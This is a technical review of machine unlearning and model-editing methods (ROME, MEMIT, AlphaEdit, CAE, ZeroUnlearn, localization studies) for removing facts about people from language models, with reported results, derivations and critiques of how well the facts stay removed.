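- Quantization, which rounds the weights to save memory. If the rounding step is 0.1, a weight that unlearning moved from 0.52 to 0.54 goes back to 0.5, as it would have without unlearning.

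Quantizing a model requires access to its weights, though a company might do it anyway to reduce running costs. The researchers applied the three methods to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B after six kinds of unlearning: gradient ascent, NPO, RMU, task vectors, PALU and attention shifting. The task vector method subtracts the weight changes that learning the facts would cause, PALU makes the model uncertain about an answer's first tokens, and attention shifting reduces attention to important words in the text to be forgotten.

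The table shows the percentage of forgotten answers that came back in Llama, rounded to the nearest whole number. It lists results for single-hop questions, which ask for one fact, and then for multi-hop questions, which require combining facts.

| Unlearning method | Sampling | Quantization | Repeating key words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42 / 56 | 86 / 89 | 52 / 63 |
| NPO | 49 / 59 | 82 / 82 | 31 / 34 |
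| Task vector | 33 / 44 | 39 / 47 | 13 / 17 |
| PALU | 4 / 6 | 4 / 13 | 1 / 2 |
| RMU | 74 / 76 | 59 / 76 | 59 / 60 |
| Attention shifting | 78 / 67 | 56 / 49 | 79 / 60 |

The high figures for quantization after gradient ascent and NPO fit the finding that such training barely changes the stored columns. PALU resisted recovery best in Llama but halved the model's score on a test of general reasoning. It did much worse in Qwen3-14B, where sampling recovered 51.8% of single-hop answers.

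Across all three models, multi-hop questions had the higher recovery rate in 40 of 54 comparisons, often by a small margin. Qian and colleagues think that unlearning suppresses the direct route to a fact and leaves the network of related facts intact. For instance, a model might refuse to give Tom Cruise's nationality but still name the continent his country is in.

Multi-hop questions can recover the facts, as one would expect if the person representation survives. The model could still extract the country internally as a step toward naming the continent, and training against the country's name never penalized the continent's name. But some multi-hop answers are also easier to guess, because there are only a few continents. Comparing the recovery rates with those of a model never trained on the facts would separate the two explanations.

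### Stronger training

Latent adversarial unlearning tries to make output-level training robust by disturbing the model's vectors during training:

min over θ of max over δ of log p(answer | h + δ)

At each step, the training searches for a small change δ to the vectors h at some layer that makes the forgotten answer as likely as possible. It then adjusts the weights θ to make the answer unlikely even with that change. A bounded loss such as NPO's can replace log p. This trains the model to resist many ways of bringing the fact back, including ones that no prompt in the training set would trigger. But the loss still depends on the answer, so the layers after δ can lower it by becoming less responsive, while the representation of the person stays the same.

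Reisizadeh and colleagues' method, PARS, prevents that solution. During training, it repeatedly fits new output matrices to several layers and penalizes the model if these matrices can produce the forgotten text. Changes to late layers alone cannot remove this penalty, because each matrix takes its layer's vectors directly as input.

PARS resisted retraining better than NPO on a benchmark of news articles, but not on TOFU. On the news benchmark, retraining on a small part of the forgotten text brought verbatim recall back to 41.5 after NPO and 26.8 after PARS, compared with 56.3 in the original model. For facts from the articles, the scores were 50.1 and 45.3, compared with 63.7 originally. On TOFU, PARS and NPO both scored 20.4 after retraining.

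A model can also resist retraining without having lost the facts. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) found that unlearning held up best when it changed the first weight matrices of the MLP layers, which correspond to A. This is probably because changing them can switch a neuron off. Ordinary training doesn't update an inactive neuron's weights, so retraining can't easily switch it back on, but its column in B could still hold the facts. A model can therefore pass a relearning test while the facts remain in its weights, and someone who edits the weights directly might recover them.

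### Testing the representation itself

Most of these studies examine the vectors where the model produces the answer, or weights in the middle and upper layers. They show that facts often survive output-level training somewhere in the model, but not that the vector at "King" is intact. Two swaps of that vector would test whether it is.

The first test takes the unlearned model's vector at "King", puts it into the original model at a layer after enrichment, and prompts that model about his home state, books and family. If the original model does no better than it does with the vector for an invented novelist, it can no longer recover the facts from the unlearned model's representation. The test should also replace the vectors at any later words to which attention heads have already copied information about him.

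The second test puts the original vector into the unlearned model. If the answers return, the later layers can still use the vector, so the loss was in the representation. If they don't, training has damaged how the later layers use it, and the representation may or may not have changed as well.

Neither exchange shows what remains in the weights. Finding out requires a relearning test, with an invented person as a control for guessing and general improvement. A further check would be to reactivate any neurons that unlearning had switched off and then retrain the model.

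No baseline model exists for a real celebrity, but Lee and colleagues found that leaving out the baseline barely changed their ranking of 150 unlearned models (rank correlation 0.994). A developer could therefore find out which method removes the most about King, but not whether that method removes enough.

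## Editing the weights that build the person's representation

Output-level training barely changes B, the matrix that holds each MLP neuron's output. Locate-then-edit methods rewrite B directly. An experimenter chooses a few MLP layers that seem to matter for recalling a fact, then calculates a change to B that makes the person's name retrieve something else. Researchers developed these methods to correct outdated facts, but they can also use them to remove a fact by replacing it with an expression of ignorance.

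### Keys and values

Locate-then-edit methods treat the activations of an MLP layer's neurons, k = σ(A·h), as a key and the layer's output, m = B·k, as the value stored under it. The key has to identify the person, so these methods compute it at the last token of the person's name.

The best-known method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They chose the layer by causal tracing, although other researchers dispute that this finds the best place to edit. The same name gives slightly different keys after different openings, so they averaged the key over 50 short random ones. They then used gradient descent to find a value v that makes the new answer likely when it replaces the layer's output at the name. Finally, they stored v under k:

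B_new = B + (v − B·k) · (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here C summarizes the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, and ᵀ turns a column into a row. The change is called rank-one because it is a single column multiplied by a single row. It adds a multiple of the same vector, v − B·k, for every input. The multiple depends on the input's key and is 1 for the person's own key.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting 7,500 false statements into GPT-2 XL, each separately. The false answer became more likely than the true one in nearly all cases, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects, the true answer was still more likely 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. When they used ordinary fine-tuning of one layer instead of ROME, that figure fell to 40.4%.

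When ROME searches for v, it penalizes any change in how the model continues "Pierre Curie is a". This penalty is meant to preserve the model's representation of who he is, so it works against removal. After an edit changed Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated text describing him as known for inventing the first vaccine. The edit left the representation of Curie in place but added a false fact, and the model then generated other false facts consistent with it.

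### Changing many facts at once

Removing a person involves many prompts. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) extended ROME to thousands of edits in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, which introduced MEMIT. MEMIT and most of its successors use some version of this update:

Δ = R K_fᵀ (K_r K_rᵀ + K_f K_fᵀ)⁻¹

- Δ is the change to add to B.
- K_f holds the keys for the facts to forget, one per column.
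- R holds the intended change in the layer's output for each of those keys. If M_f holds the new values, R = M_f − B·K_f.
- K_r holds the keys for facts to retain.
- The superscript ⁻¹ means the inverse of a matrix.

The formula comes from minimizing the total squared error. The edit should change the outputs for the forget keys by R and leave the outputs for the retain keys unchanged, so the error is ‖ΔK_f − R‖² + ‖ΔK_r‖². Setting its derivative to zero gives Δ(K_r K_rᵀ + K_f K_fᵀ) = R K_fᵀ, and multiplying both sides on the right by the inverse of the matrix in parentheses gives Δ.

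Nobody has a list of every key a model uses, so researchers estimate K_r K_rᵀ from a large random sample of text or facts, often 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, and multiply the estimate by a weight λ. A larger λ protects existing knowledge more strongly.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, Meng and colleagues edited layers 3 to 8. They first found δ, the change needed in the vector at the name by layer 8. They then edited layer 3 to supply a sixth of δ, layer 4 to supply a fifth of what remained, and so on, with layer 8 supplying the rest. Each edit alters the input to later layers, so the researchers recalculated the keys and the remaining gap every time. After 10,000 edits, the model gave the new answer 96.7% of the time. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, the figure was 21.0%, and accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 0.9%.

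### A two-neuron example

A layer with only two neurons shows why an edit spreads to other people. Suppose Stephen King's key is (1, 0), another horror novelist's is (0.8, 0.6), and a chemist's is (0, 1). The aim is to forget King and retain the other two. The matrix to invert is then

K_r K_rᵀ + K_f K_fᵀ = [1.64, 0.48; 0.48, 1.36]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its inverse is [0.68, −0.24; −0.24, 0.82]. Multiplying by King's key picks out the first row, so Δ = R·(0.68, −0.24). The table shows what fraction of the intended change R each person receives. It also gives the results for ROME and for an edit that ignores the retain keys.

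| Person | Key | MEMIT-style update | ROME | Ignoring retain keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King | (1, 0) | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Horror novelist | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Chemist | (0, 1) | −0.24 | −0.35 | 0.00 |

The novelist's key resembles King's, so an edit that makes King "unknown" makes the novelist partly unknown too. The update reduces this damage by giving the second neuron a negative weight. That weight also affects the chemist, who has nothing in common with King and would otherwise be unaffected.

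Giving the retain keys ten times the weight reduces the novelist's share to 0.10, but it also reduces King's to 0.18. With a single forget key, the novelist's share is always 0.59 times King's, so the weight λ controls how strong the edit is but not how selective it is. A real key has thousands of numbers, which leaves more room to separate people, but the model also represents far more than three people. The retain sample is random, so it may contain few facts about the novelists most similar to King.

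King's own share of 0.68 illustrates a different problem. *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (2025) points out that the weight change only approximates the intended vector, which can make an edit fail. MEMIT can make up some of the shortfall in later layers because it remeasures the remaining gap before each edit.

### Protecting other facts completely

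In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid the trade-off between forgetting and retaining. They multiplied the weight change Δ by a matrix P that removes every direction the retain keys K_r use, leaving only the directions called the null space. This makes ΔP·K_r = 0, so the retained facts stay exactly as they were.

In the two-neuron example, the novelist's and chemist's keys together span the whole plane, so the null space is empty and AlphaEdit could not change King at all. If the retain set contained only the chemist, AlphaEdit could edit King without affecting her, but the novelist would receive 80% of any change to King. In practice, Fang and colleagues also treat a direction as unused if the retain keys have only small components along it, so the protection is approximate even for facts in the sample.

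The method works well for rewriting facts. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the new answer was more likely than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reports almost the same figure, 99.3%. It also reports that performance held up to 3,000 edits but declined after about 5,000, and that the method's advantage carried over unevenly to newer model families. If removing one person takes about 70 edits, 5,000 edits would cover about 71 people.

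*Editing as Unlearning* tested all three methods as removal tools by using them to replace Llama 2 7B's answers about 40 general facts with refusals. Before editing, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones was 0.82.

| Method | Overlap on the 40 forgotten facts | Overlap on retained facts |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 |

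ROME and MEMIT broke the model. AlphaEdit kept it working, though the model sometimes answered with strange text, such as times of day, instead of refusing. The number of separate edits seems to have caused much of the damage. In a test with 80 facts, the researchers combined the questions in groups of five and gave each group a single refusal, which reduced the number of edits to 16. ROME and MEMIT then did almost as well as AlphaEdit.

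### Why separate edits conflict

The prompts "Jackie Chan was born in" and "Jackie Chan starred in" give exactly the same key at "Chan" because later words cannot affect it. A key can have only one value, but a method that treats the two facts separately will generally calculate a different change for each.

Suppose the change that makes the model answer "unknown" is (2, 1) for the birthplace prompt and (−2, 1) for the film prompt. The formula for Δ then gives the shared key some fraction of their average, (0, 1), so neither prompt receives the change calculated for it. Making the edits one after the other doesn't solve the problem, because the second edit stores its value under the same key and can overwrite the first. Prompts that put other words before the name have slightly different keys, which reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it.

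Han and colleagues designed consistency-aware editing (CAE) to make the changes agree. It has four steps:

1. Collect facts about the person from Wikidata, turn them into prompts, and have a language model paraphrase them.
2. Compute the key for each prompt at the last subject token. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the main directions in this set of keys, and CAE keeps the prompts whose keys extend furthest along them.
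3. For each prompt j, find a change δⱼ to the vector hⱼ at the name that makes the model answer "unknown". A penalty of 0.05·‖(hⱼ + δⱼ) − h̄‖² keeps the result close to h̄, the average of the vectors already edited for earlier prompts.
4. Convert these changes into edits to B with the formula for Δ, spread over several layers as in MEMIT.

About 70 prompts per person were enough. Choosing them by SVD worked better than choosing at random, mainly because it did less harm to related facts.

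The evidence for the penalty is weaker. The edited vectors for different prompts were closer together with CAE than with MEMIT, but the penalty directly rewards that. Han and colleagues varied the penalty's strength from 0.01 to 0.2 and found little difference in forgetting. They didn't run CAE without the penalty, so the better selection of prompts could account for much of CAE's advantage.

### Results for a hundred people

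Han and colleagues removed 100 people in the RWKU benchmark from Llama 3 8B, starting from the original model each time. The last column is the average of the neighbor score and 100 minus the forget score, so higher is better. EMMET is another method for editing many facts at once.

| Method | Forget score | Neighbor score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.6 | 90.7 | 55.6 |
| CAE | 15.9 | 72.2 | 78.1 |
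| EMMET | 29.0 | 79.9 | 75.4 |
| MEMIT | 26.6 | 76.4 | 74.9 |
| NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| Prompt telling the model to forget | 12.8 | 55.7 | 71.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 58.1 | 84.1 | 63.0 |

CAE clearly beat NPO here, with 10 points more forgetting and almost the same loss on neighbors. Its advantage over MEMIT is less clear, because it produced 11 points more forgetting but lost 4 points more on neighbors. On Llama 3.1 8B, CAE's lead over NPO nearly disappeared, with averages of 72.4 and 71.7.

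AlphaEdit did much worse on RWKU than in *Editing as Unlearning*. That study tested the facts it had edited and rewordings of them, whereas RWKU's questions about a person include many that no edit covered. AlphaEdit also keeps its weight change out of every direction the model uses for other facts, which may leave too little of the change to affect those questions.

CAE did little damage to general knowledge. The model's score on TriviaQA trivia questions fell from 53.5 to 52.1, while its neighbor score fell by 18.5 points. As the two-neuron example suggests, a random sample of Wikipedia facts protects general knowledge much better than it protects knowledge of the few people whose keys resemble the target's.

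A smaller experiment shows this damage more directly. Han and colleagues removed five people from the same model, one at a time, and tested it on all five after each removal. Removing Bruce Lee lowered the score on questions about Jackie Chan from 0.79 to 0.57, before they had edited Chan. Removing Chan then lowered the score for a man identified only as Warren from 0.76 to 0.26. Similar keys could explain the effect on Chan, who is a martial-arts actor like Lee. The effect on Warren is harder to explain this way and may reflect damage that accumulates over successive edits. The people already removed did stay forgotten, and the researchers present the experiment as a success for that reason.

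### Is it the best balance?

Han and colleagues' results for ten people don't support their conclusion that CAE offers the best balance between forgetting and side effects. The ten-person comparison includes versions of NPO with latent adversarial unlearning, which trains the model to resist disturbances to its internal vectors.

| Method, Llama 3 8B | Forget score | Neighbor score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
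| Original model | 76.9 | 87.6 | 55.4 |
| CAE | 12.9 | 53.5 | 70.3 |
| Adversarial NPO | 15.5 | 63.4 | 74.0 |
| Adversarial NPO with a retain term | 19.5 | 69.5 | 75.0 |
| Prompt telling the model to forget | 15.0 | 59.9 | 72.5 |
| NPO | 40.3 | 75.1 | 67.4 |

Adversarial NPO forgot nearly as much as CAE and scored 10 points higher on neighbors. Even the prompt averaged higher than CAE. On Llama 3.1 8B, the adversarial versions of NPO also averaged higher than CAE, with 70.0 to 71.2 against 67.9.

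The ranking depends on how much weight forgetting receives. In their overall score for the 100 people, Han and colleagues count forgetting twice as heavily as neighbors. With that two-to-one weighting of these two scores, adversarial NPO still leads on Llama 3, by 77.5 to 75.9, but CAE moves narrowly ahead on Llama 3.1.

Ten people are a small sample, and standard NPO did much worse on them than on the 100, which suggests that the training settings may have differed. Running adversarial NPO on all 100 people would be a fairer test. The evidence that CAE needs less data and hardware is stronger. It needs tens of examples, while training needs at least 300 per person. It also runs on one 40 GB GPU, while full training of the 8-billion-weight model takes two 80 GB GPUs.

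On TOFU's invented authors, CAE lowered the probability of the right answers from 0.99 to 0.15, compared with 0.41 for MEMIT and 0.03 for NPO with a retain term. The model's score on everything it should keep fell only from 0.635 to 0.629 with CAE, compared with 0.611 with NPO. CAE came second on the researchers' combined measure, behind a form of preference optimization that left the right answers with a probability of 0.35, so a high score evidently doesn't require much forgetting, as measured by probability.

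### Does the last subject token matter?

If the person representation is the best target, an edit at the last token of the name should work much better than one at the last token of the prompt. Han and colleagues compared the two on the same ten people. In Llama 3 8B, editing at the name gave a forget score of 12.9 and a neighbor score of 53.5, compared with 14.2 and 51.4 for editing at the end of the prompt. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were similar.

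Editing at the name therefore worked better in both models, but only by a point or two on each score. This only weakly supports the idea that a person's facts must pass through the vector at the name. Attention heads copy information about the person to the end of the prompt, which may be enough to make an edit there specific to that person.

In *ZeroUnlearn*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) used causal tracing on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. The results indicated that the MLP layers with the most influence at the last subject token were near the bottom of the model. Editing those layers substantially damaged the models' general abilities, so the researchers moved the edit to the middle layers, where the last token of the prompt has the most influence. Their published algorithm still takes its keys from the last subject token.

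An edit in the middle of the model cannot prevent the early layers from building the person's representation, or reach copies of the information already at later words. Hochman and colleagues found that facts in Llama 3.1 8B are usually available at the name's position by about layer 5, whereas Lin and colleagues illustrate their edit to that model at layer 19.

### Removing the old value

ZeroUnlearn also differs in its update, which multiplies B by a matrix D instead of adding Δ to B. Lin and colleagues choose D to steer the forgotten keys toward a neutral output and to make the layer's new outputs for those keys perpendicular to its old ones. They present this as a more complete erasure than storing a new value.

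The restriction applies to every input, though. If Michael Jordan's old output vector is on the forget list, the layer can no longer write in that direction for anyone, so the outputs for other basketball players lose any component they had in that direction.

The results fit this concern. In a test on Qwen3-4B with 50 facts from a version of CounterFact, ZeroUnlearn lowered the score for the original answers from 14.4 to 0, but it also lowered the score on related facts by about a quarter, from 12.8 to 9.4. MEMIT lowered the score for the original answers almost as far, to 0.8, and left the score on related facts at 12.8.

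The method also caused very little forgetting on RWKU. In Llama 3.2 3B, the forgetting score (lower means more forgetting) fell from 39.7 to 35.7 at the first of three difficulty levels, about the same as with NPO applied to all the weights (35.9). Some of the remaining score may come from words that a model could predict without knowing the person. Still, a method that almost completely erases the short answers in CounterFact may have little effect on a model's answers to questions about real people.

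Lin and colleagues also plotted the edited layer's outputs before and after the edit. The two sets were clearly separate, which they take as confirmation that the information is gone from the model's features. But the update forces the new outputs to be perpendicular to the old ones, so the plot would show a separation even if the rest of the model still held every fact about the person.

### "Unknown" is not the same as absent

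An edited model has an entry for Jackie Chan's name that leads to "unknown", while a model trained without any text about him would have no special entry. CAE searches for a change δ that makes this answer likely when added to h, the original vector at the name. Its loss doesn't require δ to cancel what h already contains about his films or birthplace. δ could instead act like the unknown-entity direction, producing a refusal while the facts remain in the edited vector.

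Lin and colleagues tried three neutral targets for such edits. On CounterFact, the original answers scored 0.4 when the target was an end-of-text marker, 1.0 when it was "I don't know." and 0.2 when it was "Hello." The greeting displaced the facts just as effectively as the admission of ignorance, so low scores on these tests don't show that the model has come to represent the subject as unknown.

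The other editing methods often replaced facts about Chan with made-up ones. Han and colleagues asked what nickname he acquired as a construction worker in Australia. The correct answer is "Jackie". The model's answer was "The Smiling Assassin" after editing with MEMIT and "The Bodyguard" after editing with AlphaEdit. Both count as successes under the forget score. After editing with CAE, the model's response was that it couldn't find any information about "a person named Jackie" acquiring a nickname. That response is better, but it would count as a failure because it contains the correct answer.

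To come closer to Chan's absence, an experimenter could store the value the layer normally produces for an unfamiliar name of the same kind, instead of one that leads to "unknown". The model would then treat Chan like any stranger.

That would still leave the old knowledge in B for any key that Δ doesn't affect. CAE is weaker, for example, when a question doesn't mention the person's name. The edit can also reveal who was removed. Llama's original weights are public, so anyone could subtract them from the edited ones to get Δ, and then multiply Δ by the keys of various names. The name whose output changes most would probably belong to the person who asked to be removed. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) reports that, even without the original weights, the rank-one form of a ROME edit can help identify the edited layer, and the edited weights can help identify the type of fact.

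There is some evidence that CAE affects more than direct answers. Han and colleagues scored how unfamiliar text was to the model. CAE raised this score from 227 to 275 for text about the removed people and left it at 230 for other text. NPO made text about the removed people equally unfamiliar, but it also raised the score for other text to 263.

They report no relearning test, however, and CAE may be especially vulnerable to relearning because it removes many facts with nearly the same change to the vector at the name. Retraining the model on Chan's birthplace could reverse that shared change, which might also restore the facts about his films and family.

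## Whether it matters which layers are changed

ROME and most of its successors edit early or middle MLP layers, which Meng and colleagues originally chose by causal tracing. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that edits don't work best at the layers tracing identifies, although they should if tracing shows where the model stores a fact. Researchers have argued since then about whether any method of localization helps with unlearning.

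### Causal tracing

Causal tracing compares three runs of a model. In the first, the model reads a normal sentence, such as one about which city the Space Needle is in, and the researchers save its vectors. In the second, they add random noise to the initial vectors of the name, which usually makes the model lose the answer. In the third, they keep the noise but put one of the saved vectors, v, back in its place. The effect of v is

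effect = P(answer | noisy name, v restored) − P(answer | noisy name)

In the Space Needle example, "Seattle" had a probability of 0.923 normally and 0.001 with the noise. If restoring v raised that probability to 0.5, v's effect would be 0.499. In practice, researchers restore several neighboring layers at once.

Hase and colleagues traced 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knew. Many of the facts seemed to be in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit. They then used ROME to replace each fact at nine different layers, one layer at a time, and measured success as

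(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new answer. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect there (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Knowing which layer was edited explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

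These percentages make the result look more decisive than it is. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, so much of the variation was probably just the difference between the last layer and the others, which left little for tracing to predict. But the finding held up when Hase and colleagues also tried other goals, including erasing a fact by lowering the probability of the true answer, and other methods, including MEMIT and ordinary fine-tuning of one or five layers. On average, the choice of layer then explained only 58.5% of the variation, which left more to predict, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

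The researchers suggest that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to do so. If so, an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. That would be enough to correct a fact but perhaps not to remove one, because the old fact may remain in the overridden layers. The experiments measured only the model's output, so they can't show whether the old fact is still there.

### Training only the lookup layers

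In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) looked for what remained after an edit. They call causal tracing an output-tracing method because it ranks parts of a model by their effect on the final answer. They expected such methods to favor the extraction heads and later MLP layers, which act on the answer directly. The alternative is to train only the fact-lookup layers, the early MLP layers that add information about the person to the representation of the name.

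They tested Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B on two sets of facts:

- **Athletes.** The set covers 1,567 people who play basketball, baseball or American football. Linear probes trained on each layer's vectors became much more accurate at identifying the sport between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma 7B, and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two models. The researchers took the MLP layers in these ranges as the lookup layers.
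- **CounterFact.** These facts have too many different answers for a simple probe, so the researchers used path patching, which corrupts what one component passes to another. They first found the components that directly affect the final scores, and then the MLP layers that matter most through those components.

The second procedure still measures an effect on the answer, but only along a particular path, so the contrast with output tracing is weaker for CounterFact than for the athletes.

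Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned the chosen components to give a false answer for 16 or 64 facts, while training them to preserve other facts and ordinary text. This is output-level training with most of the model frozen. The traced, lookup and random selections had the same number of trainable weights.

All the selections of layers did almost perfectly on prompts worded as in training, but they differed on other tests. When the researchers asked about the edited athletes in a multiple-choice format, models with edited lookup layers gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited anywhere else. In a relearning test, the researchers retrained the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the original answers after output-traced edits and about 20% after lookup edits. Random guessing among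 three sports would be right about a third of the time, so the 20% is not evidence that the original knowledge returned. The model probably still gave the false sport it had learned.

Probes trained on the unedited athletes gave similar results. After output-traced edits, they could still identify the original sport almost perfectly in some early layers. They identified it least often after lookup edits. This result is partly inevitable, because training only later layers cannot change the vectors in earlier ones. But it confirms that such an edit leaves the person's sport available to any other pathway in the model that can use it.

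### Compared with training everything

Output tracing is a weak baseline, so a comparison with ordinary training of the whole model is more useful to a developer. One of Guo and colleagues' experiments is closer to unlearning than to editing, because it trained the models not to associate basketball players with basketball, without giving a replacement sport. The loss was based on log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct sport. This loss levels off as p approaches zero, whereas gradient ascent keeps pushing p lower.

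| Weights trained | Basketball players, training prompt | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other athletes | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching, a faster form of tracing | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
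| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

The figures are accuracies, so the first two columns should be low. In multiple choice, models gave the correct sport far less often when the lookup layers were trained than when the layers identified by tracing were trained. But guessing among the four options would give about 25% accuracy, and training the whole model or all the MLP layers also brought accuracy down to roughly that level. The remaining advantage of training the lookup layers over training the whole model is a slightly better score on other athletes and general knowledge.

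The relearning results are similar. Guo and colleagues describe training the whole model, all the MLP layers or a random selection as "competitive" with training the lookup layers. On CounterFact, retraining recovered no more than 7% of the answers after any of the edits, so those results don't show which edit best resists relearning. The evidence that output tracing selects poor layers is therefore stronger than the evidence that targeting the lookup layers works better than not targeting particular layers.

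The explanation for the difference is also incomplete. For 16 CounterFact facts, attribution patching selected 60% of the weights in the extraction MLPs and only 9% of those in the lookup layers, as the researchers expected. But causal tracing selected 30% of the extraction weights and 36% of the lookup weights, so it did not favor extraction. On the athletes, causal tracing favored later layers in Gemma 7B but included some of the lookup layers in Gemma 2 9B.

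The main limitation of these experiments for removing a person is that they changed only one attribute per athlete, the sport. Nobody checked whether an athlete's team, birthplace or spouse also changed, and the edits weren't meant to change them. The relearning test measured whether one athlete's sport returned after the model was retrained on other athletes' sports. A test for a whole person would need to measure whether Michael Jordan's birthplace and family return after retraining on his sport. Because his facts share a representation, they might return together even though different athletes' sports did not.

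### Planting facts in known weights

A localization method can fail because location doesn't matter or because the method finds the wrong place. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, separated these possibilities by deciding in advance where the facts would go. They worked with the columns of B, the output matrix of each MLP layer. The experiment had three steps:

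1. Fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B or OLMo 2 7B on 90% of TOFU's questions. This model serves as the reference for perfect unlearning.
2. Choose 10% of the columns at random from the whole model and train only those on the remaining questions. Everything the model learns from these questions must now be in those columns.
3. Unlearn these questions by training either the same columns or a different random 10%.

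If location matters, unlearning should work better when it targets the columns that hold the facts. The researchers scored each run by how much of an answer the model needed to see before it could complete the rest. They plotted forgetting against retention as training went on and took the area under the curve, so a larger area is better.

| Method | Llama, columns with the facts | Llama, other columns | OLMo, columns with the facts | OLMo, other columns |
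|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

None of the differences was statistically significant (all p-values were above 0.3), and they went in both directions. With only five runs per setting, a small effect could have gone undetected, but a large one is unlikely.

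The losses might explain this result, since none of them specifies what the columns should become. The researchers replaced them with a loss that directly matched each MLP layer's output to the reference model's. Training the wrong columns reproduced the reference outputs about as well as training the right ones. In a separate test, three existing localization methods did slightly worse than a random choice of columns.

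This is good evidence that unlearning doesn't need to change the exact weights that hold a fact. It provides little evidence about whether to train early or late layers, because both sets of columns were spread over the whole model, so the random set included many columns in the lookup layers. Lee and colleagues also measured only what the models produced and didn't retrain them. Their scores would look the same whether changing other columns erased a fact or only cancelled its contribution.

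### LACUNA

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) added a test of whether the facts could return. They trained OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 3 7B on 1,200 synthetic people, divided into six groups. Text about each group could update only that group's 5% of the weights, while ordinary text could update all the weights. Each group's weights were scattered at random over most of the model. When each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights, the models did not reliably memorize the people.

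The forget and retain groups were stored in different weights, so the researchers could check which ones an unlearning method changed. They scored each weight by how much it changed, or by how far the change reversed what the model had learned. Localization precision is the chance that a random weight storing the forget groups has a higher score than a random weight from the rest of the model. A method that changes weights indiscriminately gets 0.5, and a perfectly targeted one gets 1.

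They tested AlphaEdit, MemFlex (which uses gradients to select parts of the model to train) and SimNPO. They also included an "oracle" that trained only the weights known to hold the forget groups, using gradient ascent with a retain term. The table shows results for email addresses in the 1B model. The first two columns give the share of tokens in the correct answers that the model still predicted.

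| Method | Forgotten people | Retained people | Localization precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100.0% | 0.515 |
| Oracle | 1.6% | 100.0% | 0.915 |

The oracle's high precision is expected because it could change only the weights that held the addresses. SimNPO made the model forget most of the addresses even though its changes were barely concentrated in those weights. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding. But SimNPO did more damage elsewhere. In the 7B model, it lowered MMLU scores by 25 to 31 points, depending on the type of data it removed, while the oracle lowered them by at most 1.5.

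To test whether the data could return, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on questions about other memorized people. They then asked about each of 100 forgotten people 200 times and counted the people whose data leaked at least once. The oracle leaked the fewest email addresses, followed by SimNPO, while AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many. For phone numbers and driver's licenses, SimNPO did as well as the oracle, despite its poor precision.

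Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust. But the oracle differed from SimNPO in both the weights it changed and the loss it used. A fair test would apply the oracle's loss to an equal number of the wrong weights, much as Lee and colleagues did with their columns. Boglioni and colleagues report no such comparison, so their results are consistent with location mattering for email addresses but don't establish it.

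Another proposal is to confine sensitive data to chosen weights during the original training, so that nobody has to find it later. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) supports this idea with selective gradient masking, a related method that trains chosen weights on chosen text. Recovering the removed knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after RMU. This approach wouldn't help someone whose data is already in a finished model, and developers would have to know at training time whose data might later need to be removed.

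### Locations that move during training

Localization is done on the model before unlearning, and training may then change which parts matter. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked such changes in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They repeatedly extracted a circuit, a small set of components and connections that reproduces the model's behavior on a task, and added up how much each connection's importance had changed. Connections involving attention changed in importance much more than those involving MLP layers.

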